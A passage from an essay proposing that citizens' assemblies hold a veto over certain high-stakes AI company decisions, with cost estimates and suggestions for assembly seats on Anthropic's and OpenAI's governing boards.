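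The veto should cover only a few actions, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, giving it command of weapons, or removing the assembly's own powers. The assembly would set limits in advance and review them every two years. The certificate would also have to specify what happens if the assembly fails to decide in time. Treating silence as consent would let the company get its way by sending members more documents than they could read, while treating it as refusal would let anyone able to stall the assembly halt the company. Keeping the previous limits in force would avoid both problems, provided they were already reasonably strict.

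Paying 1,000 members $50 an hour for 100 hours would cost $5 million. Interpreters, staff and travel would cost more than that, but the OpenAI Foundation could afford the total many times over.

Existing companies could start smaller. Anthropic's trustees, who now choose their own successors, could let an assembly fill two of their five seats. OpenAI could do the same with two seats on the Foundation's board, which would at least let outsiders see what the Safety and Security Committee reports to the board. Both changes would require the people who now hold power to give some of it up, which they have little reason to do unless someone insists.

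Campaigners are mostly looking to governments to give the people affected a say. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, wants citizens' deliberation to be a regular part of international AI governance. But outsiders have the most influence over a particular company when it needs permission. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring in 2025, but the commitments they obtained did not include a seat for the public. The company's planned stock market listing will give regulators and investors another chance to ask for one.
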